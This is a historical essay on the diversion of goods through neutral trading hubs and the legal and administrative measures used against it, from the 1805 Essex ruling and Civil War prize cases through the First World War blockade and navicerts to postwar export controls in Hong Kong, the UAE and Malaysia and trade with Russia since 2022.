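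In 1805 a British appeal court looked past these formalities in the case of the Essex. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Free Trade!*, the ship had loaded in Spain for Havana, landed its cargo at Salem in Massachusetts and taken it on board again. The judges asked whether the owner had ever meant the goods to stay in Salem, and decided against the ship. The principle, known as continuous voyage, was that a stop does not divide a journey if the shipper always intended the goods to go further. Stephen wrote that the courts "have resolved to be cheated in the same way no longer". He argued that the principle was not new, because landing the goods and paying duty had only ever been evidence of what the owner intended.

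The new test was better at identifying a voyage's real purpose, but it was much harder on honest traders. A merchant could obtain a customs certificate before sailing, but could not know in advance whether a court would believe his account of his intentions. The seizures also began without notice. American merchants protested that Britain was meanwhile licensing neutral ships to trade with Spain's colonies as long as the return cargo went to Britain. The licensing did make the rule look more like a way to win business than a weapon of war.

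The ruling did not stop the trade either, since American re-exports were higher in 1806 and 1807 than in 1805. They collapsed only in 1808, after Britain and France had each forbidden trade with the other and President Jefferson had banned American ships from sailing to any foreign port. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, the embargo damaged the American economy and created a thriving business in evading it. Before Jefferson left office in 1809, Congress narrowed the ban to Britain, France and their allies. Three years later the United States and Britain were at war, and interference with neutral trade was one of the American grievances.

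### Nassau, Matamoros and ultimate destination

During the American Civil War, the United States blockaded the Southern coast, and neutral British merchants sent goods to the South through Nassau, in the nearby British Bahamas. Ordinary merchant ships carried the goods from England to Nassau, and faster vessels took them through the blockade. American judges had to decide whether the navy could seize goods on the first leg, which appeared lawful.

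According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *The Peterhoff* (1866), judges had condemned the ship Bermuda and its cargo because the neutral port named in the papers was only a stop on the way to a blockaded one. It made no difference whether the same ship or another was to finish the journey.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *The Springbok* (1866) shows what evidence could prove such a plan. The Springbok left London for Nassau in December 1862, and a Union gunboat captured it about 150 miles short of the port. Its papers were genuine but named no consignee. The cargo was deliverable "to order", so the shippers could choose the receiver later. The papers also gave the contents of only 619 of the 2,007 packages. In the others, officials found army blankets, boots, a few sabres and tens of thousands of brass buttons, many marked C.S.N., presumably for the Confederate States Navy.

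The owners' lawyers had an innocent explanation for the gaps. They said that shippers normally sent invoices ahead by mail steamer, and that customs officers did not need a full list of goods moving between two British ports, because no duty was due on them. The papers itemised the tea, coffee and spices, they said, only because Britain kept records of dutiable foreign produce. The explanation was plausible, and the judges agreed that concealment alone did not justify taking the cargo.

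The marks on the packages were harder to explain, because they linked the Springbok's cargo to that of the Gertrude, a ship owned by Begbie, who had chartered the Springbok. The Union navy had captured the Gertrude in April 1863 after a three-hour chase towards Charleston, with a Charleston pilot on board under a false name. Both ships carried packages marked with the letter A in a diamond, and the package numbers often fell in sequence across the two ships. The Springbok had bale 779, and the Gertrude had 780, 782 and 784. The Springbok also had 976 to 987 and 989, and the Gertrude had 990 to 992. Begbie's partners in the Springbok cargo, the London military dealers Isaac, Campbell & Co., had also owned the cargo of a third captured ship, the Stephen Hart, which carried arms for the Confederacy.

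The judges released the ship because its owners seemed to know nothing of the plan. They condemned the cargo because they held that its journey from London to the blockaded coast had been a single voyage from the start. Under this doctrine of ultimate destination, the place where the goods are meant to end up matters more than the port named in the ship's papers. If the cargo's owners had meant to sell it in Nassau as part of the island's general stock, the Court would have returned all of it, including the buttons.

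The proof was circumstantial. Many marks on one ship's cargo had no match on the other's, and the judges could say only that it was "extremely probable" that the Gertrude had been waiting for this cargo. The owners weakened their case by not swearing to the claim in person or offering further evidence. The result was probably right, but it depended on the navy having captured several ships from the same network. A first-time shipper with unnumbered packages would have had a much better chance of winning.

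Matamoros, a Mexican town about forty miles up the Rio Grande and opposite Brownsville, Texas, presented a different problem. It had been unimportant before the war but suddenly became a great port. A Union warship captured the Peterhoff in the Caribbean as it sailed from London to Matamoros with a cargo worth $650,000. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the Union had not blockaded the river mouth, half of which was Mexican. A naval blockade also did not cover goods that would finish their journey by land, even if the shipper intended them for Texas from the start.

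Contraband was different, because a navy could seize it at sea whatever route it was taking to enemy forces. The judges divided goods into those made mainly for war, those useful in both war and peace, and those with only peaceful uses. They condemned the Peterhoff's artillery harness, army boots and regulation blankets, and the rest of that owner's cargo. For goods useful in both war and peace, the captors had to prove a military destination, and here they had not. The cargo also included 2,640 ounces of quinine, which the South badly needed.

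The judges admitted that this seriously weakened the blockade but said the remedy was political. The Union could occupy the Texan bank of the Rio Grande, or take over Matamoros with Mexico's consent. They also noted that the government itself allowed ships to sail from New York to Matamoros if the owners gave a bond not to supply the rebels.

Defending an innocent cargo could still be expensive. The Dashing Wave was sailing from Liverpool to Matamoros with general merchandise and coin, none of it contraband. The trial court ordered the ship and cargo returned but charged the owners more than $12,000 in costs, and they appealed to the U.S. Supreme Court.

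Britain reacted more mildly than the United States had in 1805. Earl Russell, the foreign secretary, told Liverpool shipowners in July 1862 that he could not deny the American complaints about gun-running or convict the people responsible. He was not surprised that American cruisers watched Nassau closely.

### Contraband rules in 1914

In 1909 the naval powers tried to settle the law in the Declaration of London. *Neutrality in the balance* (Kruizinga 2005) explains that the declaration sorted goods into three lists. A navy could always seize absolute contraband, such as arms, bound for the enemy. It could seize conditional contraband, such as food, only if the enemy's government or forces were going to use it. It could never seize goods on the free list. The American delegates insisted on keeping the doctrine of continuous voyage because they believed it had helped the Union win the Civil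 War. As a compromise, the declaration applied the doctrine only to absolute contraband. A warship could therefore stop rifles going to Germany through Rotterdam, but not wheat going by the same route.

Britain signed the Declaration but never ratified it. The House of Lords rejected the bill needed for ratification, partly out of fear that an enemy would use the rules to seize food bound for British ports. Even so, the navy followed the Declaration at first when war broke out in August 1914.

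German merchant ships soon disappeared from the oceans, but German trade moved to neutral ships. Exports from New York to Germany fell from $90.7 million in the year before the war to $5.8 million in its first year, while exports to Denmark, Norway and Sweden rose by almost the same amount, from $20 million to $104 million (Kramer, 2020, *Naval Blockade (of Germany)*).

Britain stretched the law to seize food bound for Germany through neutral ports. The home secretary, Reginald McKenna, cited Admiralty reports that the German government had taken over the country's food supplies. He argued that all food for Germany was therefore going to the state and counted as conditional contraband. An old British prize law, which Parliament had never replaced, allowed the navy to seize such goods at any stage of the journey. The reports were false, but the cabinet adopted the argument in an order of August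 20. By the end of the month the navy had detained 52 ships. It eventually released most of them, but their owners first had to prove that the cargo was for use in the Netherlands, and the delays hurt Dutch industry.

A further order on October 29 dealt with the kind of paperwork the Springbok had carried. Britain would now presume that conditional contraband consigned "to order" was bound for the enemy unless the owner persuaded a prize court otherwise. Two days later the Dutch government told merchants to put the final destination on every bill of lading. The stated destination could still be false, because German firms had already set up dummy companies in neutral countries to act as local buyers. Britain's own exports could also reach Germany through neutral countries, so a notice in The Gazette, the government's official journal, required British exporters to declare the ultimate destination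 of goods of any value sent to most foreign ports in Europe.

The United States was the neutral country Britain most needed to avoid offending. In September 1914 Robert Lansing, the State Department's legal expert, drafted a protest in which he accused Britain of ignoring neutral rights and recalled the War of 1812. President Wilson thought it too harsh and had his ambassador raise the matter privately. Lansing then suggested that Britain press the Dutch and other neutral governments to ban re-export themselves. American exporters could then keep selling to those countries, and any quarrel with Germany would fall to the Dutch. By late October Washington had stopped pressing Britain to accept the Declaration.

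### The Kim and the evidence of statistics

In November 1914 British warships seized four ships, the Kim, the Alfred Nobel, the Bjornstjerne Bjornson and the Fridland, on their way from New York to Copenhagen. The *British Prize Court Decision in the Chicago Packing House Cases* (1917) notes that most of the cargo was food. Food was conditional contraband, so Britain had to show that the cargo would go on from Denmark to the German government or forces.

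Sir Samuel Evans, who heard the case in 1915, relied heavily on trade statistics. *Facts from the Prize Court*, a 1916 article in the New Zealand newspaper the Press, quotes his figures for lard.

| Trade in lard | Before the war | After it began |
|---|---|---|
| Arriving in Denmark from all sources | 1.4 million lb a year, 1911–13 average | 19.3 million lb on these four ships, in under a month |
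| United States to Scandinavia, October–November | 0.9 million lb in 1913 | 50.6 million lb in 1914 |
| United States to Germany, August–December | 68.7 million lb in 1913 | 0.02 million lb in 1914 |
| United States to Scandinavia, August–December | 2.1 million lb in 1913 | 59.7 million lb in 1914 |

The four ships were carrying more than thirteen times as much lard as Denmark normally imported in a year. The last two rows show that American sales to Germany fell by 68.6 million pounds while sales to Scandinavia rose by 57.6 million, replacing about 84% of the lost trade. One of the packing companies had submitted these figures in its own defence. Evans found it practically certain that almost all the lard was intended for Germany or would end up there.

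He confiscated all but a small part of the cargoes. The decision affected 42 vessels and the shipments of several large American meat packers, including Armour and Swift, according to a cable in the Dominion (1915), another New Zealand newspaper.

The judges in the Springbok case had connected particular packages to particular smugglers. Evans used a new kind of proof, inferring the destination of one cargo from total imports, which cannot show where particular barrels were going. Some of the lard could have been for Danes who were selling their own butter and bacon to Germany. But the four ships alone carried nearly seven pounds for every person in Denmark, and Danes could hardly have eaten that in addition to the other shipments. The inference was strong because normal imports were small and stable and the increase was huge. It would have been much weaker for a product with fast-growing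 demand, or if the excess had been only 30%.

The statistics were also weak evidence of who in Germany would get the food. Evans concluded that it was for the army and navy, and the cargoes did include hundreds of thousands of tins of meat that looked like military supplies, but the lard could just as easily have gone to civilians.

According to *A treatise on the law of prize*, when the Foreign Office told neutral governments to take their complaints to the prize court, they replied that they saw no use in going to a court under the British government's control. In 1916 Britain's highest court for such appeals partly addressed this objection in the case of the Zamora, a Swedish ship. It ruled that prize judges must apply international law, and that the government could not change that law by issuing an order. Even so, a neutral merchant who won in court had lost the use of the ship and cargo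 for months.

### The Netherlands Overseas Trust

Both sides put pressure on the Dutch government. German planners had decided before the war not to invade the Netherlands because a neutral neighbour could bring in supplies, and the army chief, Helmuth von Moltke, had called the country Germany's "windpipe". A treaty also guaranteed free traffic on the Rhine. When the Dutch restricted grain exports in August 1914, their envoy in Berlin so feared a German attack that he drove to the border to ask for a change of policy.

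The government got around this for grain by acting as the consignee itself and promising that the grain would stay in the country. It later did the same for copper and petroleum, but refused to give this guarantee for all contraband because that would have been hard to reconcile with neutrality.

Dutch businessmen offered to give the guarantee instead. In November 1914, bankers, merchants and shipping companies founded the Netherlands Overseas Trust. Because it was a private company, the treaties did not bind it. Francis Oppenheimer, the British commercial attaché, later claimed he had proposed the idea to them in October. Kruizinga doubts this, because British policy at the time was to get the guarantee from the Dutch government, and the same businessmen had told Oppenheimer in September that they would not take on the job.

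Whoever thought of it, the scheme made one body the receiver of contraband goods from overseas. It worked roughly as follows.

1. A Dutch importer signed a contract not to re-export the goods to Germany or its allies. As Hansard (1916), the record of Parliament, reports, the importer also had to deposit securities or a bank guarantee and use a shipping line that had joined the scheme.
2. If the goods came from Britain, the exporter needed the Trust's written consent to get an export licence. Hansard (1915) adds that the Trust's guarantee also covered anything made from the goods.
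3. The exporter consigned the cargo to the Trust, and the ship made a short stop in a British port for inspection.
4. The Trust delivered the goods to the importer. If the importer broke the contract, the deposit was at risk.

The Trust was in effect a trusted consignee for an entire country. Dutch traders, who knew the market and had reason to fear losing their own imports, took over the work of judging each buyer's intentions from British officials. *Nelson's history of the war* reprints a British memorandum that describes similar agreements made by merchants in Sweden, Norway, Denmark and Switzerland, some limited to products such as rubber and cotton.

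The arrangement had conflicts of interest. According to 1914-1918-Online's *Netherlands Overseas Trust (NOT)* (2014), the founders asked for a favour in return, and the Allies took several luxury goods from the Dutch East Indies off the contraband lists. Traders sold these on to Germany at great profit. The Trust's chairman, Cornelis van Aalst, was also president of the Dutch Trading Company, which shipped coffee and tobacco from the Indies.

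Smaller leaks were harder to measure. The British government admitted in its memorandum that an importer could leave Dutch customers short and sell to Germany, and that the temptation grew as the blockade pushed up German prices. It judged that the amounts "cannot be large", but it was defending its own policy and offered little evidence. Searchers also found rubber in the post on neutral steamers, in packets marked as samples of no value.

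Dutch exports to Germany did not fall at first, which helps explain why Berlin was slow to object. Kruizinga adds that German agents sent home few reports on the Trust, and that in May 1915 the Trust set up a committee for German contraband to keep up the appearance of serving both sides. Much of what reached Germany was legal under the agreement because it was exempt or Dutch in origin.

The Trust kept food and raw materials coming into the Netherlands, but it somewhat weakened Dutch sovereignty because a private company was conducting economic diplomacy with one side in the war. People began to call it a state within the state. Its relations with Britain were excellent in 1915 and 1916 but worsened later, when German submarines made the compulsory stop in a British port nearly impossible.

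### Import quotas and home-grown food

At a conference in Paris in June 1915, the French proposed to limit each neutral country's imports of a product to the pre-war level. Officials would make the same comparison as in Evans's judgment, but before the goods sailed, and would not need to prove where any particular shipment was going. Britain and its allies then made agreements with the Netherlands, Denmark and Sweden.

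The Trust helped to track rationed imports. A later contract, reproduced in the U.S. State Department's *Joint Agreement between the Governments of Great Britain, France, and Italy*, required it to report these imports monthly, regardless of which ships had carried them.

A quota limits how much can leak, but it also cuts off a country whose needs have grown for legitimate reasons. Nor does it prevent substitution. Dutch farmers could sell their own food to Germany while Dutch families ate imports, without any importer breaking a promise. Kramer reports that in the first half of 1916, food worth five million gold marks reached Germany from the Netherlands every day, perhaps as much as 28.5% of all German imports by value. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, told a secret meeting that Germany would have lost the war early that year without supplies from the neutrals.

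To close this gap, the Allies had to control what the Dutch did with their own produce. By the autumn of 1916, Britain had persuaded them to limit food exports to Germany. The United States had defended its trade with these countries while it was neutral, but it entered the war in April 1917 and from July stopped almost all exports to the Netherlands. Dutch food exports to Germany dwindled to nothing in 1918. The U.S. State Department also told its minister in The Hague that future American exports would go to the Trust, on a guarantee that the Dutch would use them as intended.

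By 1918 Germany was importing only a fifth of its pre-war volume. It is still uncertain how much of this fall the controls on neutrals caused. Kramer points out that almost half of Germany's oil-seeds had come from the British Empire, which stopped selling to an enemy, and that Russia had supplied much of Germany's imported grain and fodder. In his view, much of what Germans called a blockade was the Allies' refusal to sell.

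The blockade's role in Germany's hunger is also uncertain. Between 478,500 and 800,000 civilians died of diseases related to hunger and malnutrition during the war. Many historians blame the blockade, but two-thirds of the men who worked on German farms had joined the army, and the area under wheat and potatoes fell by almost a third. The controls probably made the shortages worse, so they harmed German civilians as well as neutral merchants.

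### From search at sea to the navicert

All these arrangements relied on a patrol in the North Atlantic. The Royal Navy's Tenth Cruiser Squadron, which grew from eight ships to about forty, stopped merchant ships between Scotland, Norway and Iceland. It sent suspicious ones to Kirkwall in Orkney, where customs officers examined the cargo and papers and telegraphed the details to London. A committee there decided whether to release the ship, have part of its cargo unloaded or refer the case to the prize court.

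The officers could not search everything, so they needed to know which ships to search. Informants and consular staff in neutral countries collected ships' manifests and information about merchants, banks and insurers. Kramer regards this commercial intelligence as essential to the blockade. With it, officers often searched a ship to confirm what officials in London already suspected.

In 1916 Britain began to offer navicerts, short for "navigation certificates", which let exporters get American cargoes bound for Scandinavia approved before the ship sailed. An exporter gave the British embassy in Washington details of the goods and the consignee, and the embassy telegraphed them to London. Officials there checked them against their intelligence files and the importing country's quota. If they approved the shipment, the exporter received a certificate that normally got the cargo past the patrols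 without a long delay.

The certificates gave exporters the certainty that the Essex ruling had taken from an earlier generation. An American firm could learn before loading that the British government distrusted its Danish customer, and refusing an application caused much less diplomatic trouble than seizing a ship. Exporters could still defeat the system by misdescribing their goods, because the certificate covered the goods as declared. The system also required neutrals to accept that a foreign government could approve or veto their trade with each other.

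The navicert scheme was voluntary, but an exporter who shipped without a certificate risked a long delay at Kirkwall. Britain revived the scheme in December 1939 and made it compulsory in July 1940, after Germany had occupied the coast from Norway to France. The navy could now treat cargo without a certificate as liable to seizure. Shipowners who refused to cooperate could also lose access to British-controlled fuel, insurance and repairs.

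Peacetime export controls have no equivalent to the wartime inspections at Kirkwall. If BIS suspects that servers being transferred between planes in Seoul are bound for a front company, it cannot send a patrol to seize them or make the owner prove to an American prize court that their destination is innocent. It can stop further sales, much as the United States did to the Dutch in 1917, but that also puts pressure on honest buyers.

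## How did trading hubs respond to export controls after 1945?

Governments that imposed export controls after 1945 no longer had wartime patrols to stop goods, so they needed the trading hubs to do it. Hong Kong was an early test. The British colony depended largely on trade with China, but by the end of 1950 British and Chinese troops were fighting each other in Korea.

### Hong Kong and the embargo on China

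Hong Kong's colonial government began restricting trade almost a year before the United Nations called for an embargo. It banned exports to North Korea in June 1950, and in August it banned sales to China of about 200 strategic items, including petroleum. It added 100 more items in December and others in March 1951, when it also gave itself broad powers to stop smuggling.

On 18 May 1951 the UN General Assembly called on all members to embargo strategic goods to China. According to the government's *Hong Kong Yearbook* for 1951, the colony followed Britain and other Commonwealth countries in widening its export controls, and began requiring import licences for the same goods. Officials could then see who had imported a controlled item as well as who had applied to export one.

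The United States also put direct pressure on Hong Kong through its embargo of December 1950, which covered shipments to Hong Kong and Macau as well as China. Merchants lost heavily, and factories ran short of American raw materials. US officials visited Hong Kong during 1951, and the United States later relaxed the ban, allowing controlled shipments of materials for legitimate use there. But at the end of 1951, lubricating oil, chemicals, raw cotton and tinplate were still hard to get.

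London set Hong Kong's foreign policy, so the colony could hardly have refused to join the embargo. But the American ban gave local factory owners their own reason to want controls that Washington would trust.

Hong Kong's trade fell somewhat less suddenly than *GIS Through The Years*, Hong Kong Government Information Services' later history of itself, suggests when it says that the city's "reason for existence vanished at the stroke of a pen". Cargo volume fell by more than a million tons in 1951, from 7.1 million the year before. The value of trade grew by an average of 35% a year between 1947 and 1951, according to *Two Decades of Economic Achievement*, and then dropped sharply in practically all categories of goods. In 1956 and 1957 China took only about 4% of Hong Kong's exports, compared with roughly a sixth in the late 1940s.

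The embargo was one of several causes of the fall in trade. Schenk, in *Hong Kong's Economic relations with China 1949-55*, describes two other shocks. Retreating Nationalist forces blockaded Shanghai and the Pearl River, and in December 1950 the United States froze Chinese-owned dollar assets. Beijing also insisted on barter wherever it could, which left less room for a middleman. Because all this happened within about two years, it is hard to say how much of the lost trade was due to the embargo alone.

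Smuggling increased, and the government had to spend more on preventing it. Hong Kong Customs records that the Chinese and Hong Kong governments had signed an agreement in January 1948 to fight "rampant" smuggling around the colony's waters, so boats, routes and contacts already existed when the embargo made them more valuable. The amount smuggled is uncertain because customs records don't include goods that were smuggled successfully.

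Many small trading and shipping firms in Hong Kong were soon in financial trouble, and some businesses considered leaving. Others turned to manufacturing, although it took years to convince foreign buyers that Hong Kong manufactured goods as well as re-exporting them. The shift to manufacturing probably made the controls easier to accept, but nobody had planned it, and a hub without factories or cheap labour might have resisted for longer. The old trade revived once China reopened to foreign business.

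### CoCom's certificates

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee on Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. CoCom was not based on a treaty. Its members eventually included Japan and every NATO country except Iceland, according to the National Academies, the American scientific advisory body. Officials met in Paris to agree on what to control, and each government then applied the controls under its own law.

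This left an obvious problem with re-exports. An American company could sell a machine to a buyer in France with a proper licence, and the buyer could send it to Moscow. CoCom's answer was a procedure called import certificate and delivery verification. BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 748* still sets out the American version, for goods coming into the United States. For a French buyer of American goods, it would have worked roughly like this:

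1. The buyer asked the French government for an import certificate, declaring that the goods would enter the French economy and that nobody would re-export them without permission.
2. French officials validated the certificate, and the buyer sent it to the American supplier.
3. The supplier presented it to the US government when seeking an export licence.
4. If Washington asked for a delivery verification, French officials confirmed after the goods arrived that the buyer had received them.

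Unlike the Netherlands Overseas Trust's guarantee, CoCom's certificate involved the buyer's own government, which could prosecute a buyer who broke the promise.

The import certificates and delivery checks were looser than they sound. CoCom's 1959 *Memorandum from the United States Delegation on the IC/DV Procedure* discussed an Italian firm that wanted one certificate for all its imports of American electronic measuring instruments. The Americans replied that they already received such certificates from other members, each valid for six months and covering unlimited quantities. Deringer, a customs broker, notes that officials typically verify delivery from customs records, without looking at the goods. Verification therefore showed, at least on paper, that a machine had reached France, but the machine could have left again the following week.

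Austria and Hong Kong, though outside CoCom, also used the certificates, according to the National Academies. In the 1980s American legislation allowed the administration to drop some licence requirements for non-members whose controls were comparable to CoCom's in practice. A hub that stopped diversion could therefore expect easier access to American technology, which was a better offer than Hong Kong had received in 1950.

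### The VAX computers

The VAX was a powerful minicomputer made by the American company Digital Equipment Corporation. It had many civilian uses, which made it easy to order under an innocent description, although newspapers called the equipment in the 1983 case a missile-guidance system.

The Press' *Computer probe* (1983) reported that the company had apparently delivered the equipment to South Africa, which was outside CoCom. From there it travelled towards Europe on the Elgaren, a Swedish container ship. Time's *Last-Minute Bust in Hamburg* reports that American officials warned their West German colleagues only a day before the ship was due in Hamburg for a seven-hour stop. A judge refused a search warrant because the evidence was too weak. Three appeal judges overruled him as the deadline approached, and officers seized the computer.

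More crates had gone on to Sweden. The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* reported that police and customs officers watched four of them in the port of Helsingborg over a weekend and held them on the Monday, an hour before they were due to leave for the Soviet Union. The officers acted even though Sweden was neutral and did not belong to CoCom.

Investigators linked the shipment to Richard Mueller, a West German businessman whom the United States had put on a list of forbidden customers in 1981. Time reported that he still bought two other VAX computers from Digital's West German subsidiary between 1981 and 1983, with Deutsche Integrated Time, a firm he controlled, as the buyer on paper. Those machines went missing inside a CoCom country, so the detour through South Africa was only one way around the controls.

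As in the wartime blockades, the searchers relied on intelligence, and in Hamburg even a tip from Washington did not convince the first judge. His refusal was defensible, because a court that lets officers open cargo on a vague suspicion will also delay a lot of legitimate trade. Three appeal judges heard the Hamburg case at short notice, but most suspicious shipments do not get such a hearing.

### The Khan network

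A. Q. Khan, a leading figure in Pakistan's nuclear programme, sold uranium enrichment equipment and designs to Libya, Iran and North Korea. On 4 October 2003 the German-flagged ship BBC China made an unscheduled stop at Taranto in Italy while carrying parts for gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that separate the kind of uranium used in bombs. RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux* recounts that the ship had loaded in Dubai and was on its way to Libya.

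The containers bore the name of a Malaysian company. On 10 November, CIA and MI6 officers asked the Malaysian police for help, according to the Royal Malaysia Police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police* (2004). The nonproliferation researcher Stephanie Lieggi says that the company SCOPE made centrifuge components and that Khan's closest aide, B. S. A. Tahir, operated from Malaysia. In Dubai, the network used a front company called SMB Computers.

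The Malaysian workshop made parts that looked to many people like ordinary precision engineering, and Dubai supplied a company name and a port. Salisbury (2018), in *Exploring the use of 'third countries' in proliferation networks*, explains that procurement agents are drawn to third countries because a stop there hides the real buyer from manufacturers, licensing officials and intelligence services.

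Dubai had long been a transit point for sensitive goods. Dunne (2012), in *Strategic Trade Controls in the United Arab Emirates*, traces the UAE's role back to at least 1982, when a shipment of Chinese heavy water, which some reactors use, passed through on its way to nuclear programmes in India and Argentina. He attributes this role partly to good ports, political stability, easy company registration in the free zones and old trading ties with Iran. In 2010 Iran still took 17% of the UAE's re-exports. The UAE had no law on strategic exports until 2007, but Dunne points out that few states had comprehensive controls before April 2004, when UN Security Council Resolution 1540 obliged all states to adopt controls.

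### Did American pressure produce the UAE's law?

In February 2007 BIS proposed a list of "Destinations of Diversion Concern". BIS's *Country Group C* (2007) gave the criteria, which included a large volume of transit and transshipment, inadequate controls, a demonstrated inability to stop diversion and a government unwilling or unable to help intercept shipments. Another criterion was that the government was not directly involved in the diversion, so the list was for negligent hubs rather than states that smuggled on purpose. Sellers to a listed country could expect more licence applications, stricter reviews and delays while officials made extra end-use checks.

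The notice named no country, but Shulman (2007), writing for the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, urged BIS to make the UAE one of the first countries it named. Export Law Blog's *BIS to UAE* reported that BIS's assistant secretary, Christopher Padilla, had complained of the UAE's "alarming lack of oversight" and had warned that the United States would act if the UAE did not adopt controls within months.

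The Emirati cabinet approved a draft law in March. Inside Trade's *UAE Develops Export Control Law In Joint Effort With U.S* (2007) reports that the economy minister, Sheikha Lubna al-Qassimi, said on 12 March that her government had written it with the US Commerce Department and that she was "very confident" the UAE would stay off the list. Padilla soon told American officials that the UAE would not be on the list, according to a Financial Times report cited by the export lawyer Clif Burns (2007). The UAE's president issued the law on 31 August, and BIS never created the list.

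The UAE had been drafting its export control law long before the threat that seemed to bring it about. The US Embassy Abu Dhabi's cable *Federal Export Control Law Stalled by Internal Jurisdiction Fight* (2004) describes a bill, based on an American template, that was already stuck in November 2004. The Federal Customs Authority and the Ministry of Justice were fighting over who would run the controls. The Authority also expected the poorer emirates, which depended on their own customs revenue, to resist any change that might give it a claim to a share. A month later the UAE told the United Nations that it expected to finish the law "in the very near future".

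By July 2006 the American ambassador was pressing Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, Dubai's ruler and the UAE's prime minister. When the head of Dubai's ports, customs and free zones began to explain how hard it was to control re-exports to Iran, the sheikh interrupted him and said, "We can make the law and control what we can," according to the US Embassy Abu Dhabi's *VP/PM Mohammed bin Rashid on Counterproliferation, Iraq Concerns* (2006). The government had set up a committee on export controls by mid-February 2007, about ten days before BIS published its notice.

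That September, Issa Baddour, one of the law's drafters, gave American officials his account of how it was written. According to the US Embassy Abu Dhabi's *Successful US - UAE Legal/Regulatory Workshop* (2007), he dated the work to about 2004 and mentioned Resolution 1540, American workshops and consultations with about twenty public and private institutions. The drafters modelled the section on strategic goods on Singapore's law because they saw the UAE as a similar trading hub, and they made sure it covered the free zones.

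None of these witnesses is neutral. American diplomats were likely to notice American influence, and an Emirati official had reason to present the law as his country's own choice. But nobody could have written and negotiated a federal export law in the few weeks between the notice and the cabinet's approval, so the threat to list the UAE did not produce the draft, although it very probably ended the delay. Dunne writes that most observers see the threat as the decisive point. The UAE was already under American pressure before February 2007, since the law's template was American and the ambassador had been asking for the law for some time.

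### What the law changed

Soon after the law passed, the UAE used it to shut down 40 local and foreign companies, according to the Stimson Center's *Export Controls in the United Arab Emirates* (2009). But in 2009 many officials and businesspeople saw little sign of regular enforcement. The deputy head of Dubai's Iranian Business Council said the law "virtually had no effect". The government feared that stricter checks would send trade to other Gulf ports, Singapore or China, and it did not want to provoke Iran.

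The UAE also lacked technical staff. At the 2007 workshop, Emirati officials seemed shocked by how many licences the United States issued every year, and worried that they would not have the experts to review applications. They asked the United States to tell them in advance about licensed American goods that were coming to the UAE or passing through it. The request was sensible, because a country that trades machine parts without making them has few engineers who can recognise a sensitive one, while the exporting government has already examined the item.

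The status of the UAE's list of controlled goods was unclear. Baddour said that the UAE had published an old version of Singapore's list and that Singapore was about to add more than 1,000 items. Dunne wrote in 2012 that the UAE had yet to publish a list formally, and argued that officials could not fully enforce the law without one. He also suggested that the government may have rushed the law to relieve pressure from Washington, since it amended the law within a year of passing it.

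Dunne credits most of the real progress to the UAE's desire for nuclear power. The UAE announced its plans in 2008, and foreign suppliers needed to know that their equipment would not end up in Iran. In January 2009 it signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States and gave up the right to enrich uranium. Some members of Congress wanted to hold up the agreement until the UAE dealt with diversion to Iran. That April the UAE created a permanent committee to license strategic goods, and it later gave its new nuclear regulator a role in reviewing applications.

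The nuclear programme gave the UAE a reason to keep working on controls after the threat of listing had gone. Its effect is hard to separate from other pressures, because the Security Council was tightening its sanctions on Iran in the same years. By 2012 the rules needed to carry out the 2007 law were still in draft.

The United States has sometimes eased controls on a hub for reasons other than its record on re-exports. In July 2026 BIS made more licence exceptions available for the UAE and moved it into a more trusted country group. BIS cited the UAE's status as a defence partner and its support for an American military operation, according to Global Sanctions' *US eases UAE export controls* (2026).

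### Traffic moves to Malaysia

Dubai's controls on transshipment were still imperfect when smugglers began to move elsewhere. Lieggi reports that Malaysian ports became noticeably more popular with them after Dubai tightened those controls. Iranian buyers in particular gave American suppliers false information about the end user and had the goods sent through Malaysia. Between August 2008 and the spring of 2010, the United States charged, convicted or sentenced defendants in at least six cases involving military technology sent through Malaysia.

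This is hard to reconcile with the claim that Dubai's law had no effect. A few company closures may have been enough to make traffickers nervous, even if most cargo still went through. American investigators may also have started looking harder at Malaysia, in which case some of the apparent shift came from better detection. Six prosecutions are too few to tell whether either explanation is right.

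In 2004 Malaysia told the United Nations that it needed no help with export controls, although it had no comprehensive law. MASSA's *The Strategic Trade Act (STA) 2010* says work on one began in 2005, after Resolution 1540, and the trade ministry's *Strategic Trade Act 2010* also gives the resolution as the reason for the law. American experts helped with the drafting, and German officials ran seminars for an EU programme. In February 2009 the US ambassador said publicly that Malaysia lacked political will.

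The Parliament of Malaysia passed the *Strategic Trade Bill 2010* (2010) in early April of that year, days before Prime Minister Najib Razak went to Washington for President Obama's Nuclear Security Summit. The bill covered exports, transit, transshipment and brokering. Lieggi describes it as one of the "house gifts" that governments brought to the summit, and according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Malaysia Finally Adopts National Export Controls*, it spared Malaysia embarrassment there. Arms Control Wonk (2010) noted that the government denied any connection between the bill and the summit.

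The denial is not very convincing, because a bill five years in preparation could have passed in any week, and Najib wanted better relations with Washington. But the summit explains the law's timing better than its existence, since Malaysia was already obliged to adopt it in some form. Lieggi also reported a warning from diplomats in Malaysia that many officials would be reluctant to stop a high-tech shipment without clear proof that it was meant for a weapon, which is very hard to get.

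### Trade with Russia since 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union and their partners banned the sale of electronics, machine tools and many other goods to Russia. This time the hubs had no UN resolution to follow, because Russia can veto Security Council sanctions. Turkey, the UAE and the Central Asian states did not join the sanctions. Hong Kong's chief executive, John Lee, said in October 2022 that the city would not enforce sanctions imposed by individual countries. In 1950, by contrast, Hong Kong's colonial government had begun restricting trade with China before the UN asked it to.

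Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Armenia belong to a customs union with Russia, so goods can cross into Russia with few border formalities. In *The Eurasian Roundabout* (2023), Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov compared Western exports of sanctioned and unsanctioned products to Russia and to these three neighbours. Exports of sanctioned products to the neighbours rose more than exports of unsanctioned ones, which suggests that traders were passing some of the sanctioned goods on to Russia. If the neighbours had been buying more only because their economies were growing or because Russians had moved there, both kinds of exports should have risen together.

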